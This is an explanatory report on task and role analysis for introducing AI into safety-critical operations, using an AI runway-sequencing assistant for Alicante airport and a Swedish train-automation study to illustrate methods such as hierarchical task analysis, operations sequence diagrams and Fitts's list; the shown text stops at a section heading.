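# Task and role analysis for reducing the risks of AI in operational systems

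## What task and role analysis is, and the example used throughout

Task and role analysis is a family of methods for deciding who does what when people and machines share work in which errors can cause harm. Analysts use it to describe the work, divide it between people and machines, decide who may overrule whom, and look for ways the division could go wrong. The methods come mostly from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other. Many of them long predate the current wave of AI, but more workplaces now need them for AI systems. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on human and organisational factors aspects of implementing new technologies* (2025) includes screening tables that help organisations judge what human problems an AI system is likely to raise. The consultancy Adelard has examined, for Britain's nuclear regulator, how AI would affect safety on nuclear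 sites.

One air traffic control project has applied many of these methods to the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a tool that suggests to airport tower controllers the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes how ISA works and the results of each method.

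### The basic terms

An *operational system* consists of the people, equipment, software and procedures doing live work in which errors can cause harm. In a control tower, for example, the system includes the controllers, their radar and radios, the pilots they talk to and the rules they all follow. Stroeve and colleagues insist on assessing the whole system because safety does not depend on the AI component alone. The same component can be harmless or dangerous depending on the people, procedures and conditions around it.

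A *task* is a piece of work with a goal, which a person, a machine or both together carry out. Putting the next few aircraft in order and clearing one of them for take-off are both tasks. A *function* is something the system has to achieve whoever does it, such as keeping landing and departing aircraft apart. *Function allocation*, or allocation, means deciding which tasks, or parts of tasks, go to people and which to machines.

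A *role* is the set of tasks, authority and responsibility that one person or machine holds. *Authority* means the power to carry out or stop an action, and *responsibility* means being answerable for the outcome. It is possible to have one without the other. For example, an operator may have to answer for a result that he or she had no practical chance of changing. Much of role analysis is finding such cases before an accident happens.

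Whether a machine can hold responsibility is less clear than the definition suggests. Stroeve and colleagues write that responsibility shifts towards the system as automation rises, and passes to it fully at the highest level. They also require that an AI system's decisions be traceable to an accountable person or organisation. The second statement is the better guide for design, because software can hold tasks and authority but cannot answer to an inquiry. Somebody in the tower or in the firm that built the software therefore has to hold the responsibility that goes with its role.

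The results of the analysis have to be recorded in a form that binds the people who build and run the system. A *design artefact* is a document or model that fixes part of the design, such as a requirement, interface specification, procedure or training plan. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use matters because an argument that ISA is safe at Alicante with a controller watching would do little to show that it is safe at a busier airport or in an unattended tower.

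### What AI changes

Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, writes that conventional automation with stable inputs does exactly what its code prescribes, and that a software analyst can explain the code however complex it is. In machine learning, a training procedure instead adjusts a model until its outputs fit past cases, and nobody writes down the resulting rule.

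This is a problem for safety work, because hazard analysis largely means working out what happens when part of a system departs from its intended behaviour. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) finds that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour and make decisions opaquely. Both make hazard analysis very difficult. They also limit testing, because a tester can show that the system did well on the cases tried but has weak grounds for expecting the same in the cases between them.

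The errors can also be harder to spot. When a radar feed drops out, a conventional display may well show a gap or a fault message. A model that predicts landing times can keep producing a time in seconds when its inputs are strange, and a wrong time looks just like a right one. Kirwan mentions the "plausible fabrications" of chatbots. Although ISA contains no chatbot, a mistaken landing time poses the same problem for the controller.

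Performance is least predictable in conditions that the training data don't cover. The developers trained ISA's landing-time model on simulator exercises, and Stroeve and colleagues list unusual winds and aircraft with odd speed profiles, such as military aircraft, as conditions that the training set may not have covered. A controller who has watched the tool perform well for months in ordinary traffic has learned little about how it will perform in those conditions.

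Updates are a further difficulty because they can change the behaviour people have got used to. Adelard separates pre-trained systems, which stop learning before deployment, from systems that go on learning in operation. For the latter, an assurance argument would have to show that every possible change of behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Pre-trained systems are easier to assure, but they stay fixed only until somebody retrains them. Vatn and Myklebust (2026), in *Human factors in the age of AI*, point out that user testing of rule-based software could end once the system was clearly ready, but that it is much harder to tell when a machine learning system is ready. The requirements from ISA's early focus groups have controllers giving the tool real-time feedback "for continuous learning and adjustment", but the framework that Stroeve and colleagues applied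 to ISA covers only systems that do not change in operation.

Conventional automation has also surprised its users, so AI is not a complete break with the past. Kirwan recalls that cockpits with electronic displays initially brought a spate of "automation-assisted accidents". He also reports an argument that AI is just more automation until it can take initiative and negotiate with its human colleagues. ISA has not reached that point, so controllers may find working with it much like working with any other advisory tool. The differences matter more for whoever has to show that its advice is reliable.

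### The Intelligent Sequence Assistant

ISA came out of HAIKU, a European research project on AI assistants in aviation. Its developers built it for Alicante, Spain's busiest single-runway airport, where arrivals and departures have to share the runway. They wanted to get more aircraft through safely and to reduce controllers' mental workload at peak hours.

The only learned part of ISA predicts how many seconds remain until an arriving aircraft lands, based on the aircraft's characteristics, position and speed. It uses XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. There are two models, one for each runway direction. The training data came from about 1,000 hours of simulation exercises specific to Alicante's approach patterns, with roughly 10,000 landings and as many departures.

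The predicted landing times then go to a conventional optimiser, along with departure gates, taxi times, assigned take-off times, aircraft models and wake turbulence categories (a measure of how much disturbed air an aircraft leaves behind it). The optimiser uses linear and mixed-integer programming, which are standard mathematical methods for finding the best solution within a set of constraints. It produces a proposed runway order with a time for each aircraft. Another module writes a short explanation, and the controller sees the result on the electronic flight strips, the on-screen slips that each represent one aircraft.

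The split matters for anyone looking for errors, because an optimiser can work perfectly on the numbers it receives and still produce a bad order. An invented example, which is no part of the published results, shows how. Suppose a departing aircraft needs 100 seconds from take-off clearance until it is clear of the runway, and the rules demand another 30 seconds before the next arrival lands. The departure may go first only if

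predicted time to landing ≥ 100 + 30 = 130 seconds.

If the model predicts that the arrival is 145 seconds away when it is really 120, the optimiser will let the departure go first, with a real margin of 20 seconds instead of the required 30. If the model makes the opposite error, the optimiser will hold the departure unnecessarily. Either 25-second error reverses the order of the two aircraft, and the strips look equally orderly in both cases. ISA's designers confirmed in a review that the tool gives no uncertainty estimates that might warn the controller.

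The controller keeps full authority over the sequence. ISA is at level 2A in the scheme of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which means the machine proposes a solution and the human validates it or chooses another. The scheme runs from 1A, where the human takes all the decisions, to 3B, where no human operator remains. The controller's role was a design choice, as Kirwan describes an earlier concept for HAIKU's tower assistant in which the AI could take certain actions on the same runway unless the controller vetoed them.

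### The resequencing of RYR, KLM and BAW

Stroeve and colleagues show how ISA works with an example involving three aircraft. In the original order, an aircraft with the call sign prefix RYR lands first, KLM321 takes off second and BAW412 lands third. BAW412 is approaching too fast. ISA can detect this farther out than a controller normally would, and it calculates that the gap between KLM321's take-off and BAW412's landing will be too small. BAW412 might have to go around (abandon the landing and climb away), and KLM321 might have to abort its take-off.

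ISA therefore proposes a new order in which RYR lands, then BAW lands, then KLM takes off. The slot numbers on the strips begin to blink. A magenta box with an upward arrow and the number 2 marks BAW's move up the sequence, with the explanation "BAW412 approaching too fast".

A controller who agrees with the change works to the new order and lets the BAW land before the KLM departs; there is no accept button to press. To reject the change, the controller clicks on KLM321 and gives it take-off clearance by radio. ISA then registers the click and restores the KLM to second place and the BAW to third. The controller can also deal with the cause by calling the speeding aircraft.

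ISA's new sequence also stays on display if the controller does nothing. The strips blink for ten seconds and then stop. This saves a busy controller an action, but once the blinking stops, a sequence that the controller has considered looks the same as one that the controller never noticed. The controller still has authority, because no aircraft moves without a clearance, but now exercises it from a list that ISA has rearranged.

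ISA is still a prototype, and it had not gone into operation at Alicante airport when Stroeve and colleagues published their paper in July 2026. Controllers have used it only in a high-fidelity simulator of the Alicante tower, so everything known about how people work with it comes from simulated traffic. Stroeve and colleagues judge that the final prototype completed level 5 of the nine-level technology readiness scale but not yet level 6, because the last simulations showed that the design still needed changes.

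### The chain of work

Each step of the analysis produces something that a later step needs.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the work | Interviews, observation, procedures, design notes | Task breakdown; time-ordered chart of who knows, decides and does what | Designers, hazard reviewers |
| Allocate tasks | Task description, operators' needs, machine's abilities | List of tasks for people and for the AI | Software and interface designers |
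| Check the allocation | Proposed allocation, trials of people working with AI | Allocation confirmed, changed or marked as untested | Design team, management |
| Define the human role | Allocation, workload, skills | Authority, responsibility, training needs | Operating organisation, trainers |
| Find failures | Time-ordered chart, experienced operators | Hazards, causes, safeguards | Designers, trainers, test planners |
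| Write design documents | Results of the earlier steps | Requirements, interface specifications, procedures, training plans | Developers, operators, testers |
| Test and argue safety | Prototype, requirements, critical scenarios | Test results, design changes, safety case | Management, regulator |

Real projects do not follow the rows strictly. ISA's developers settled the division of tasks in early focus groups with controllers and supervisors, and drew their time-ordered chart to prepare for the hazard review. HAIKU as a whole also produced a task analysis of current and future aviation roles, which the European Commission's CORDIS page, *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, lists among the project's public reports.

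Stroeve and colleagues roughly estimate that task analysis for ISA took four people two days and the hazard review took one day, while the simulation took eight people 90 days. It makes sense to do the shorter steps first, since the simulation team can use their results to choose which situations to simulate.

### Who catches the errors

Vatn and Myklebust observe that AI in operational systems more often transforms the operator's work than removes the operator. The new work tends to include catching the AI's mistakes. Adelard expects that people may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge. Assigning this task takes only one sentence in a procedure, but doing it is much harder when the errors look plausible and the operator has other aircraft to handle. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post,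 Woods and IJtsma (2025) warn that poorly calibrated assumptions about how people will interact with AI often lead to breakdowns.

ISA depends on an assumption of this kind. Its design team said that the human always has the final say and can change the sequence or switch the tool off "if the ATCO [air traffic controller] notices that the AI is failing". The hazard review recommended testing scenarios in which ISA is wrong, to see whether controllers would notice. According to Stroeve and colleagues, nobody has run that test yet.

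## Describing the work, without the AI and with it

Whether a controller notices a bad sequence depends partly on what they are doing when the strips change. The analysis therefore starts by describing the work as people do it today, and then as they would do it with the AI. The first description shows what the AI would replace or disturb, and the second gives designers and hazard reviewers specific steps to examine.

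### Why procedures are not enough

*Work-as-done* means how people really perform a job, as opposed to how procedures describe it. The two differ because nobody can write a procedure for every situation, and experienced people use their own judgement where the procedures don't apply.

Dominic Furniss, a human factors consultant, gives an example from intensive care in Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*. While researching automation in hospitals, he learned that nurses sometimes gave drugs without a prescription. Hospital rules forbade this, but nurses did it when a patient needed a drug urgently and no doctor was available. They judged for themselves when the risk was acceptable. An experienced nurse might, for instance, continue a drug the patient was already receiving or give one of the less potent drugs.

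An AI prescribing system built from the hospital's rules might block those doses. Nurses would then have to delay treatment or find a way round the system, and the new workaround could be more dangerous than the old one. The project suggested instead that the nurse record the unprescribed dose and the system immediately flag it for a doctor to review. The nurses replied that this could never go into the system, because managers who learned of the practice would "double down and exclude it".

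This is one consultant's recollection, without figures for how often it happened, but it shows that an analyst who works from procedures alone misses both the unofficial step and the conditions under which skilled people think it is safe. It also shows that staff have to trust the analyst, since a nurse who expects punishment will just recite the rules. Some workarounds are bad habits that the new design should stop, but nobody can decide which ones until the analyst knows about them.

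Analysts usually combine several methods. Observation picks up things people do but don't think to mention, but a few shifts in a tower may not include an emergency. Interviews can cover rare events and the reasons for an action, although people's accounts tend to be neater than the events were. In a walk-through, an operator goes through the task step by step at the workplace or a mock-up and explains each action. The analyst can stop the operator to ask questions, but the time pressure of the real task is missing.

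ISA's developers did something close to a walk-through, showing controllers static pictures of the display and taking them through normal traffic, heavy traffic, poor weather and emergencies. According to Stroeve and colleagues, these sessions produced requirements for interaction speed, message length and display colours.

*Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* (Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that analysts first define where the task begins and ends, because this determines whom they need to observe and interview. It also recommends including AI specialists on the team from the start, alongside people who do the job and human factors specialists. The AI specialists can then explain what is technically possible and see the real work before committing to a design.

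### Hierarchical task analysis

Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) is the best-known way of organising what the observations and interviews produce. Researchers at the University of Hull developed it because the older time-and-motion studies, designed for repetitive factory work, captured little of the skill of people who controlled chemical plants and power stations. Its first purpose was to work out what training people needed. Ergonomists have since used it for interface design, function allocation, error prediction and workload assessment, as Stanton recounts in *Hierarchical task analysis* (2006).

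The analyst states the overall goal and splits it into sub-goals, then splits those in turn. The lowest level consists of operations, which Caird-Daley, Fletcher and Baker define as the observable actions an operator has to perform. For each goal that is split, the analyst also writes a *plan*, which states when to do its parts and in what order. A flowchart in *Human factors methods* (Stanton, Salmon and Rafferty, 2013) adds a check after each split. The analyst asks whether the parts adequately describe the whole, revises them if they do not, and then decides for each part whether to split it further.

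The breakdown below covers runway sequencing without ISA. It is an illustration, not part of the published results. A real breakdown would require observing Alicante's controllers.

| No. | Goal or operation | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Get arrivals and departures safely through one runway | Do 1 all the time. Do 2 when an aircraft joins the queue or a gap changes. Do 3 for each aircraft in turn. Do 4 whenever a gap becomes too small. |
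| 1 | Follow the traffic | Do 1.1 to 1.3 in any order and keep repeating them. |
| 1.1 | Check the arrivals' positions and speeds on the radar | |
| 1.2 | Check which departures are ready | |
| 1.3 | Look at the runway | |
| 2 | Decide the order | Do 2.1, then 2.2, then 2.3. |
| 2.1 | Estimate when the next arrival will land | |
| 2.2 | Judge whether a departure fits in before it | |
| 2.3 | Put the strips in order | |
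| 3 | Clear the next aircraft | Do 3.1. If the runway is free, do 3.2 and then 3.3. |
| 3.1 | Check that the runway is free | |
| 3.2 | Give the clearance by radio and mark the strip | |
| 3.3 | Watch the aircraft carry it out | |
| 4 | Repair a gap that is too small | Do 4.1 if there is time. Do 4.2 if the departure has no clearance yet. Do 4.3 if neither is enough. |
| 4.1 | Ask the arriving aircraft to slow down | |
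| 4.2 | Hold the departure | |
| 4.3 | Tell the arriving aircraft to go around | |

Much of the useful information is in the plans. Under plan 0, a gap can become too small while the controller is talking to a pilot (3.2). A designer who had only the list of operations might assume the controller is free to consider a new suggestion whenever the software produces one.

The analyst also needs a rule for when to stop splitting operations, since the splitting could continue down to finger movements. The Usability Body of Knowledge, an online reference for interface designers, gives the P × C rule, where P is the probability that somebody performs the operation inadequately and C is the cost if that happens. The analyst stops splitting an operation once the product of P and C is small enough to ignore.

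Some invented figures show how the rule works. Suppose that a controller misjudges a gap (operation 2.2) badly enough to cause a go-around once in 500 decisions, and that each go-around costs 15 minutes, or 900 seconds. Suppose also that a controller misplaces a strip (operation 2.3) once in 100 decisions and takes 5 seconds to correct it. Then

P × C for misjudging a gap = 1/500 × 900 = 1.8 seconds per decision

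P × C for misplacing a strip = 1/100 × 5 = 0.05 seconds per decision.

Misplacing a strip is five times as common, but misjudging a gap loses 36 times as much time on average. The analyst should therefore look more closely at 2.2 and leave 2.3 alone. Lost time is a poor measure of severity when the worst outcome is a collision, and a team may have no reliable error rates, but even a rough ranking helps. The chapter *Hierarchical Task Analysis* describes splitting goals as a search for the significant sources of error, so that changes can be made where they will improve performance most.

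### Cues, judgements and tacit knowledge

Operation 2.2 also shows a limit of HTA. An observer can see a controller look at the radar and then clear a departure, but cannot see the judgement in between. Analysts study this hidden part of the work with *cognitive task analysis*, a group of methods for finding out which cues people notice, how they judge them, and what tacit knowledge they use (knowledge they find hard to put into words).

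In interviews, questions about particular cases tend to work better than general ones. A controller asked how to judge a gap may well repeat the training manual. It is more useful to ask about the last time they changed a decision about a gap, what prompted the change, and what a trainee would have missed.

The answers matter for ISA because its learned model uses only the aircraft's characteristics, position and speed. Suppose controllers also allow for crews who sound unsure on the radio, or for an airline whose pilots are slow to line up. ISA would have no access to either cue. Stroeve and colleagues report that controllers in the simulations felt ISA was a bit conservative and sometimes inefficient. The lack of such cues is one possible explanation, and interviews would be an easy way to look into it.

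Zinsli and colleagues suggest adding such methods to an HTA where the task needs them. They name ACTA as one of these methods and spell it out as "Activity-Centred Task Analysis", although it usually stands for Applied Cognitive Task Analysis.

### Looking closely at screens and communication

The analyst can examine parts of the work more closely with two further methods. In a *tabular task analysis*, the analyst sets out, for each operation, what the operator sees, how they use the controls, what feedback they get and what could go wrong. Stroeve and colleagues recommend it where displays, controls and alarms are critical. For a take-off clearance at Alicante, the table would include the strip the controller clicks, the words spoken to the pilot, and the chance of clicking the wrong strip.

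In a *link analysis*, the analyst counts how often people move, look or talk between one place and another. The layout matters most where the links are busiest. If everything depends on one link, such as a single radio channel, its failure could stop the work. In a tower, an analyst could count how often the controller looks from the window to the radar and the strips, then repeat the count with ISA switched on. If the controller looks at the screen much more often to read the explanations, they may be spending less time watching the runway.

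Neither method is necessary for every task. An HTA or a timeline covers the whole job, and the team can then pick out the few operations that need this much attention. For ISA, Stroeve and colleagues report only a timeline.

### The as-is table

An HTA doesn't necessarily record what people need to know or how they learn it. Zinsli and colleagues add both in an *as-is table*, which has a column for each subtask. They developed the method in AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic management. Their example is a fictitious company that installs heating and ventilation systems and wants AI to help it prepare quotations.

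The middle column below shortens their entries for one subtask. The right-hand column applies the same rows to runway sequencing and is an illustration.

| | Analysing project data (Zinsli and colleagues) | Judging whether a departure fits in (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Know enough to set the requirements for the heating system | Use the runway well without letting two aircraft get too close |
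| Human task | Collect data on the building and on earlier projects, look for patterns and risks, check technical and legal limits, set the requirements | Estimate the landing time and the time the departure needs, then decide which goes first |
| Knowledge | The project's scope and limits; how to interpret the data | How different aircraft slow down, how quickly crews line up, what the local wind does |
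| Learning | Studying earlier projects; feedback from colleagues and customers | Seeing after each decision how large the gap turned out to be |
| Organisation | Others provide information | Other controllers hand over the arrivals and bring departures to the runway |

The learning row is easy to overlook because nobody schedules this learning. A controller who estimates a landing time finds out a minute or two later whether the estimate was good. If ISA makes the estimate, the controller still sees the aircraft land but has no guess of their own to compare with the result. After a few years, the tower could be relying on controllers to catch ISA's mistakes when they have had little practice at making these estimates themselves. Zinsli and colleagues use these rows later in their method to assess the role the AI would leave for people.

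The table need not list subtasks in the order people do them, and a subtask that people repeat all day appears only once. It therefore works best alongside an HTA, whose plans show the order and the interruptions. The published example is fictitious, so it shows how to fill in the table but not whether the table would catch problems that another method would miss.

### Adding the AI to the description

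Once the team has described today's work, it can write the future version, with the AI as one of the actors. Human Reliability illustrates the change with a simple industrial task. Without AI, the operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. With AI, the task has seven steps:

1. The AI monitors the reading continuously.
2. The AI alerts the operator to a deviation.
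3. The operator reviews the AI's recommendation.
4. The operator confirms or overrides it.
5. The AI makes the adjustment.
6. The operator monitors the result.
7. The supervisor reviews the AI's log and approves.

People had three steps before and now have four. The operator now reviews, confirms and monitors instead of reading the gauge and touching the valve. Someone who only crossed out the automated steps in the old list would miss this new work.

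The same analysis of goal 2 in the runway breakdown gives a similar result (again as an illustration). ISA's learned model estimates the landing time, its optimiser judges whether a departure fits in, and the software updates the order on the strips. A machine now does all three of the controller's old operations. But the controller has to notice that the order has changed, decide whether the new order makes sense, and either follow it or clear a different aircraft. To decide whether it makes sense, the controller may still need to estimate the landing time, but after seeing ISA's answer.

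### ISA's operations sequence diagram

An HTA shows how the parts of a job fit together, but it doesn't show what each person and machine knows at a particular moment. For this, ISA's team drew an *operations sequence diagram* (OSD), which is a time-ordered chart of what each of them knows, decides and does. They based it on discussions with controllers, data scientists and the interface designer, and kept it in an Excel spreadsheet. Stroeve and colleagues publish its first two time steps, which cover the moment when BAW412 turns out to be approaching too fast. In simplified form:

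| | Start (T0) | Ten seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Real state | Aircraft data suggest that BAW412 is faster than expected and the order needs to change | Resequencing begins, and ISA signals BAW412 and KLM321 |
| Controller's awareness | Unaware of a possible change | Becomes aware that ISA is resequencing |
| What the controller believes | ISA will help if needed | ISA has become active |
| What ISA computes | The controller is unaware of the aircraft's state | The controller has been made aware of the possible change |
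| Display | Shows the existing order | Shows the word "resequencing", a blinking magenta cell and BAW412's speed in magenta |
| Controller's action | None | Takes in the information and waits |
| Who is in control | The controller | The controller |

The separate rows for the real state, the controller's belief and ISA's computation let the team look for disagreements between them. A single row for "the situation" would hide any disagreement by making it look as if the controller and ISA both had the correct picture. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, say that the diagram can reveal where the human and the AI are "out of synch".

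The remedy for a disagreement depends on its cause. In the earlier example of the 25-second error, ISA's predicted landing time differs from the real one, and better data or a warning of uncertainty might help. If ISA is right but the controller hasn't seen the new order, better predictions won't help, and the team has to improve the alert.

This second problem is realistic. The published diagram shows the controller becoming aware of the change within ten seconds, which is an assumption about how well the display works. Kirwan and colleagues report that some participants in the first round of trials missed the arrows marking a change of sequence. ISA can display a signal, but the published list of its inputs includes nothing that would indicate whether the controller has looked.

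A controller who misses the signal could also reject the proposal without meaning to. This example is inferred from the published description of ISA, and nobody has reported it happening. With the old order still in mind, the controller clicks on KLM321 and clears it for take-off. Since that is also how a controller rejects a proposal, ISA would restore the old order. The strips would then match the order the controller had in mind, although BAW412 would still be coming in too fast. A team that found this problem in its OSD might ask for a second warning whenever a clearance goes against a recent proposal.

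The published extract could be improved in two places. Its row for the real state begins "Aircraft data suggest", but ISA also works from aircraft data. If the data are wrong, the rows for the real state and ISA's computation will be wrong in the same way, and the diagram will show no disagreement. The analyst should decide what is true in the scenario and record separately what the data show. The row for ISA's computation describes only the controller's awareness. It would be more useful if it included the predicted landing time, since that is the number the learned model can get wrong.

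Kirwan and colleagues describe four scenarios that the team worked through with OSDs. The first was the resequencing itself, with a controller who followed ISA's suggestion and one who disagreed. In the second, the connection between ISA and the display failed, and the controller went on reading an old sequence, so the team asked for a way for the controller to check the connection at any time. In the third, an unannounced flying-school aircraft appeared on the radar without an automatic strip, and the controller had to create one by hand. The team concluded that ISA needed to fit such strips into the sequence. The fourth was a change of shift during a resequencing, which led to a proposal to add a short ISA briefing to the handover checklist.

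An OSD suits the later hazard review (HAZOP) because reviewers can go through it step by step, but they can only examine steps that someone thought to include.

### A railway example

Researchers in Sweden used task analysis to work out how automatic train operation (ATO) would change train drivers' jobs. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) present the results in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, part of a European rail research programme. They treat ATO as automation rather than AI, but, as with AI, the analysts had to describe a job that nobody on that line yet does.

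Railways describe automation in grades. In the first grade, GoA1, the driver controls the train, and a protection system can brake if the driver goes too fast. In GoA2, the ATO system accelerates, brakes and stops at stations, while the driver stays in the cab to supervise and take over when necessary.

The analysis of today's work covered the X52 Regina, a passenger train on the Iron Ore Line in northern Sweden. A researcher rode on regular services and watched the routine work, and drivers then validated the description of the operating process. The analysts listed the tasks of both the driver and the onboard staff, from preparing the train to shutting it down. Parts of the published text read like a rulebook, but it also includes practical details. For example, drivers brake earlier and accelerate more gently when crushed leaves make the rails slippery, and they sometimes get out to clear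 snow and ice.

To describe GoA2, the analysts went through the current tasks and used published research to judge how each would change. They found that drivers would make fewer operational decisions but have more responsibility for safety-critical interventions. On slippery rails, for example, the ATO system would limit the braking force using stored data about the line or live data, so it would need data to replace what an experienced driver now learns by looking at the track. Somebody would have to supply those data and keep them up to date, which may be a new task for a person outside the cab.

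On the X52, the onboard attendant closes the doors in cooperation with the driver, but the European operating principles for ATO give the job to the driver in both GoA1 and GoA2. The analysts therefore removed door closing from the attendant's tasks in GoA2, even though those principles give the attendant no such task in GoA1 either. The change comes mostly from comparing an observed practice with a written rule, rather than from automation. In GoA2, the attendant would still watch the platform for trapped passengers while the driver, who would be concentrating more on the systems in the cab, closed the doors. An analyst who had read only the operating principles could easily have missed that this split needs attention.

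Drivers checked the description of the process in GoA1, but the description of GoA2 is a projection, and Dressler and colleagues say the tasks and risks still need validation through expert workshops or field observations. They also propose extending the analysis to traffic controllers. Their report describes a separate Dutch simulation in which traffic controllers and network controllers had a higher workload with ATO trains. This is a good reason for the extension, because an analysis confined to the train would not have found the increase.

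### Where these methods fall short

The result of an HTA depends heavily on the analyst. Two analysts could watch the same controller and divide the job differently. One might treat watching the runway as a separate goal, while the other puts it under giving clearances, where a designer would pay less attention to it. The check in the flowchart doesn't solve this, because the same analyst decides whether the breakdown is adequate. It helps to have operators correct the result, as the Swedish drivers did, or to have a second analyst break down part of the task independently.

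The work is also slow. *The development and testing of a semi-automated Hierarchical Task Analysis process* describes the labour as one of the method's biggest limitations. Changes add to the labour, because moving one task may mean renumbering others and rewriting the plans. A team that redesigns its software every few weeks will be tempted to let the analysis go out of date.

A more basic problem with describing future work is that HTA gives no assurance that people will do a new task the way the analyst has written it down. The Usability Body of Knowledge warns that HTA focuses on existing tasks and is not a predictive tool. Stanton lists error prediction among its uses, which is also reasonable, because an analyst can take a sound description of a task and predict where people will make errors in it. ISA's OSD came from discussions with people who knew the tower and the software well,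 but it still described work as they imagined it. The team can mark each assumption, such as "the controller notices within ten seconds", and replace it with what people do once there is a prototype to try.

Open-ended work with language models is even harder to describe. Stroeve and colleagues did not study generative AI, and they expect it to need additional approaches. The lack of a fixed sequence is only part of the difficulty, since HTA's inventors had complex, non-repetitive work in mind and its plans can include conditions and repetition. An analyst can list the valves and switches available to a control room operator, but someone working with a language model can type anything, and their next request often depends on an answer that may differ each time. An entry such as "ask the AI to analyse the project data" looks like one operation but may involve an hour of conversation.

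It may be more practical in such cases to leave the conversation as a single box and describe what surrounds it. The analyst can still establish what the person is trying to achieve, what information the model may use, what it may do without permission, and who checks the answer before anyone acts on it. A maintenance planner might spend an hour discussing a fault with a language model in a way no HTA could set out, but a named person still needs to approve the resulting work order.

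## Deciding which tasks go to people and which to AI

Once analysts have described the work, the easiest way to divide it is to give the AI everything it can do and leave people the rest. Kirwan calls this the "left-over principle" in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. Its flaw is that people get whatever the AI can't easily do, whether or not they can do it well or take over when the AI fails.

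Engineers and psychologists have been working on better methods since the 1950s. ISA's developers began more simply, by asking tower staff.

### ISA's role table

The focus groups that settled ISA's tasks, together with the first display mock-ups, took ten people about five days. Stroeve and colleagues publish the resulting requirements, shortened here:

| | Controller | ISA |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Decide who uses the runway, working from ISA's sequences. Monitor and adjust the sequence as conditions change. Handle exceptions and emergencies, which take priority over ISA's suggestions. | Compute the best sequence of arrivals and departures. Keep it up to date with surveillance, weather and runway data. Give alerts and recommendations on the display. |
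| Dealings with the other | Receive suggestions. Give real-time feedback "for continuous learning and adjustment". Update aircraft status and manage the strips. | Receive feedback to refine and adjust the sequencing algorithms. Give controllers clear information they can act on. |
| Limits | | Single-runway airports only. Suggest at most the next three aircraft. |

Broadly, ISA does the calculations and the controller makes the decisions, but the division isn't always clear. According to the table, ISA uses weather data, yet the landing-time model has no direct information about the wind. Either another part of the software or the controller has to allow for unusual winds, and the table doesn't show which.

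Giving emergencies to the controller partly follows the left-over principle, but it is still reasonable because controllers train for emergencies. However, an early safety review found that the project had not yet considered how a fuel emergency, a hijacking or military activity might affect ISA. A controller could be handling an emergency while ISA keeps rearranging the strips.

The table's requests for feedback conflict with the assessment by Stroeve and colleagues if the model learns from that feedback during a shift, because the assessment leaves out systems that learn in operation. To avoid this, developers could store the feedback, retrain the model and test the new version before anyone uses it. A controller's click can still change the current sequence without changing the model.

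Stroeve and colleagues list ISA's failure to adapt to each controller's working style as a weakness, and they suggest that the developers consider individual advice. But they warn that such advice could expose controllers and their employer to more liability and make the tool less useful for safety. Teamwork and training could also suffer if ISA's risk assessments differed for each controller.

### Fitts's list

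The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published the best-known allocation method in 1951, in a report on air traffic control. It consists of eleven statements about what people and machines do better. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...*, reproduce the list, which in shortened form reads:

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
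|---|---|
| Detecting very faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light and sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant facts | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
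| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The analyst starts with a list of functions, compares each one with these statements, and marks it for a person, a machine or both.

The list gives mixed results for ISA. It correctly assigns the optimiser's work to the machine, because applying fixed rules to a set of numbers is deductive. But predicting landing times from roughly 10,000 simulated landings is inductive, and the list reserves inductive work for people. Some entries are also out of date. For example, few designers today would rely on human memory for long-term storage. Later researchers have revised the list several times, but their revisions don't answer the deeper objections to it.

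Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that people and machines complement each other, and that comparing them is the wrong place to start. If engineers can describe a task precisely enough to score a person and a machine on the same scale, they can probably build a machine to do it. The comparison therefore tends to favour the machine.

SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a report from a European aviation project, summarises further objections that Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised in 2002. The lists treat the abilities of people and machines as fixed. Automation also changes the job and adds new tasks, as in the valve example, but the lists encourage designers to think that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the job unchanged. An analyst who compared abilities only for the original tasks would miss the new ones.

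Neelam Naikar and colleagues, in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), add that whether a person or an AI is better at a task depends on the circumstances. ISA might predict landing times better than a controller in ordinary traffic but worse when a military aircraft arrives. They also find it ironic that the lists often leave people monitoring the automation for long periods, which people are not very good at.

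Some researchers defend the lists. SafeTeam cites Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou, who pointed out in 2014 that Fitts's list applies to both physical and mental functions. The list is also easy to understand and makes designers think about human limits early. Fitts himself meant it as general guidance rather than binding rules. SafeTeam also states that the approach has improved performance and people's awareness of the situation, but doesn't describe the evidence.

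Naikar and colleagues accept that the strengths and limits of people and machines still matter. The list works reasonably well as a first screening, especially if the team then tests the comparison on the actual task. ISA's developers did something like this when they compared sequences from their first prototype with those controllers produced in the same kind of exercise.

### Stages and levels of automation

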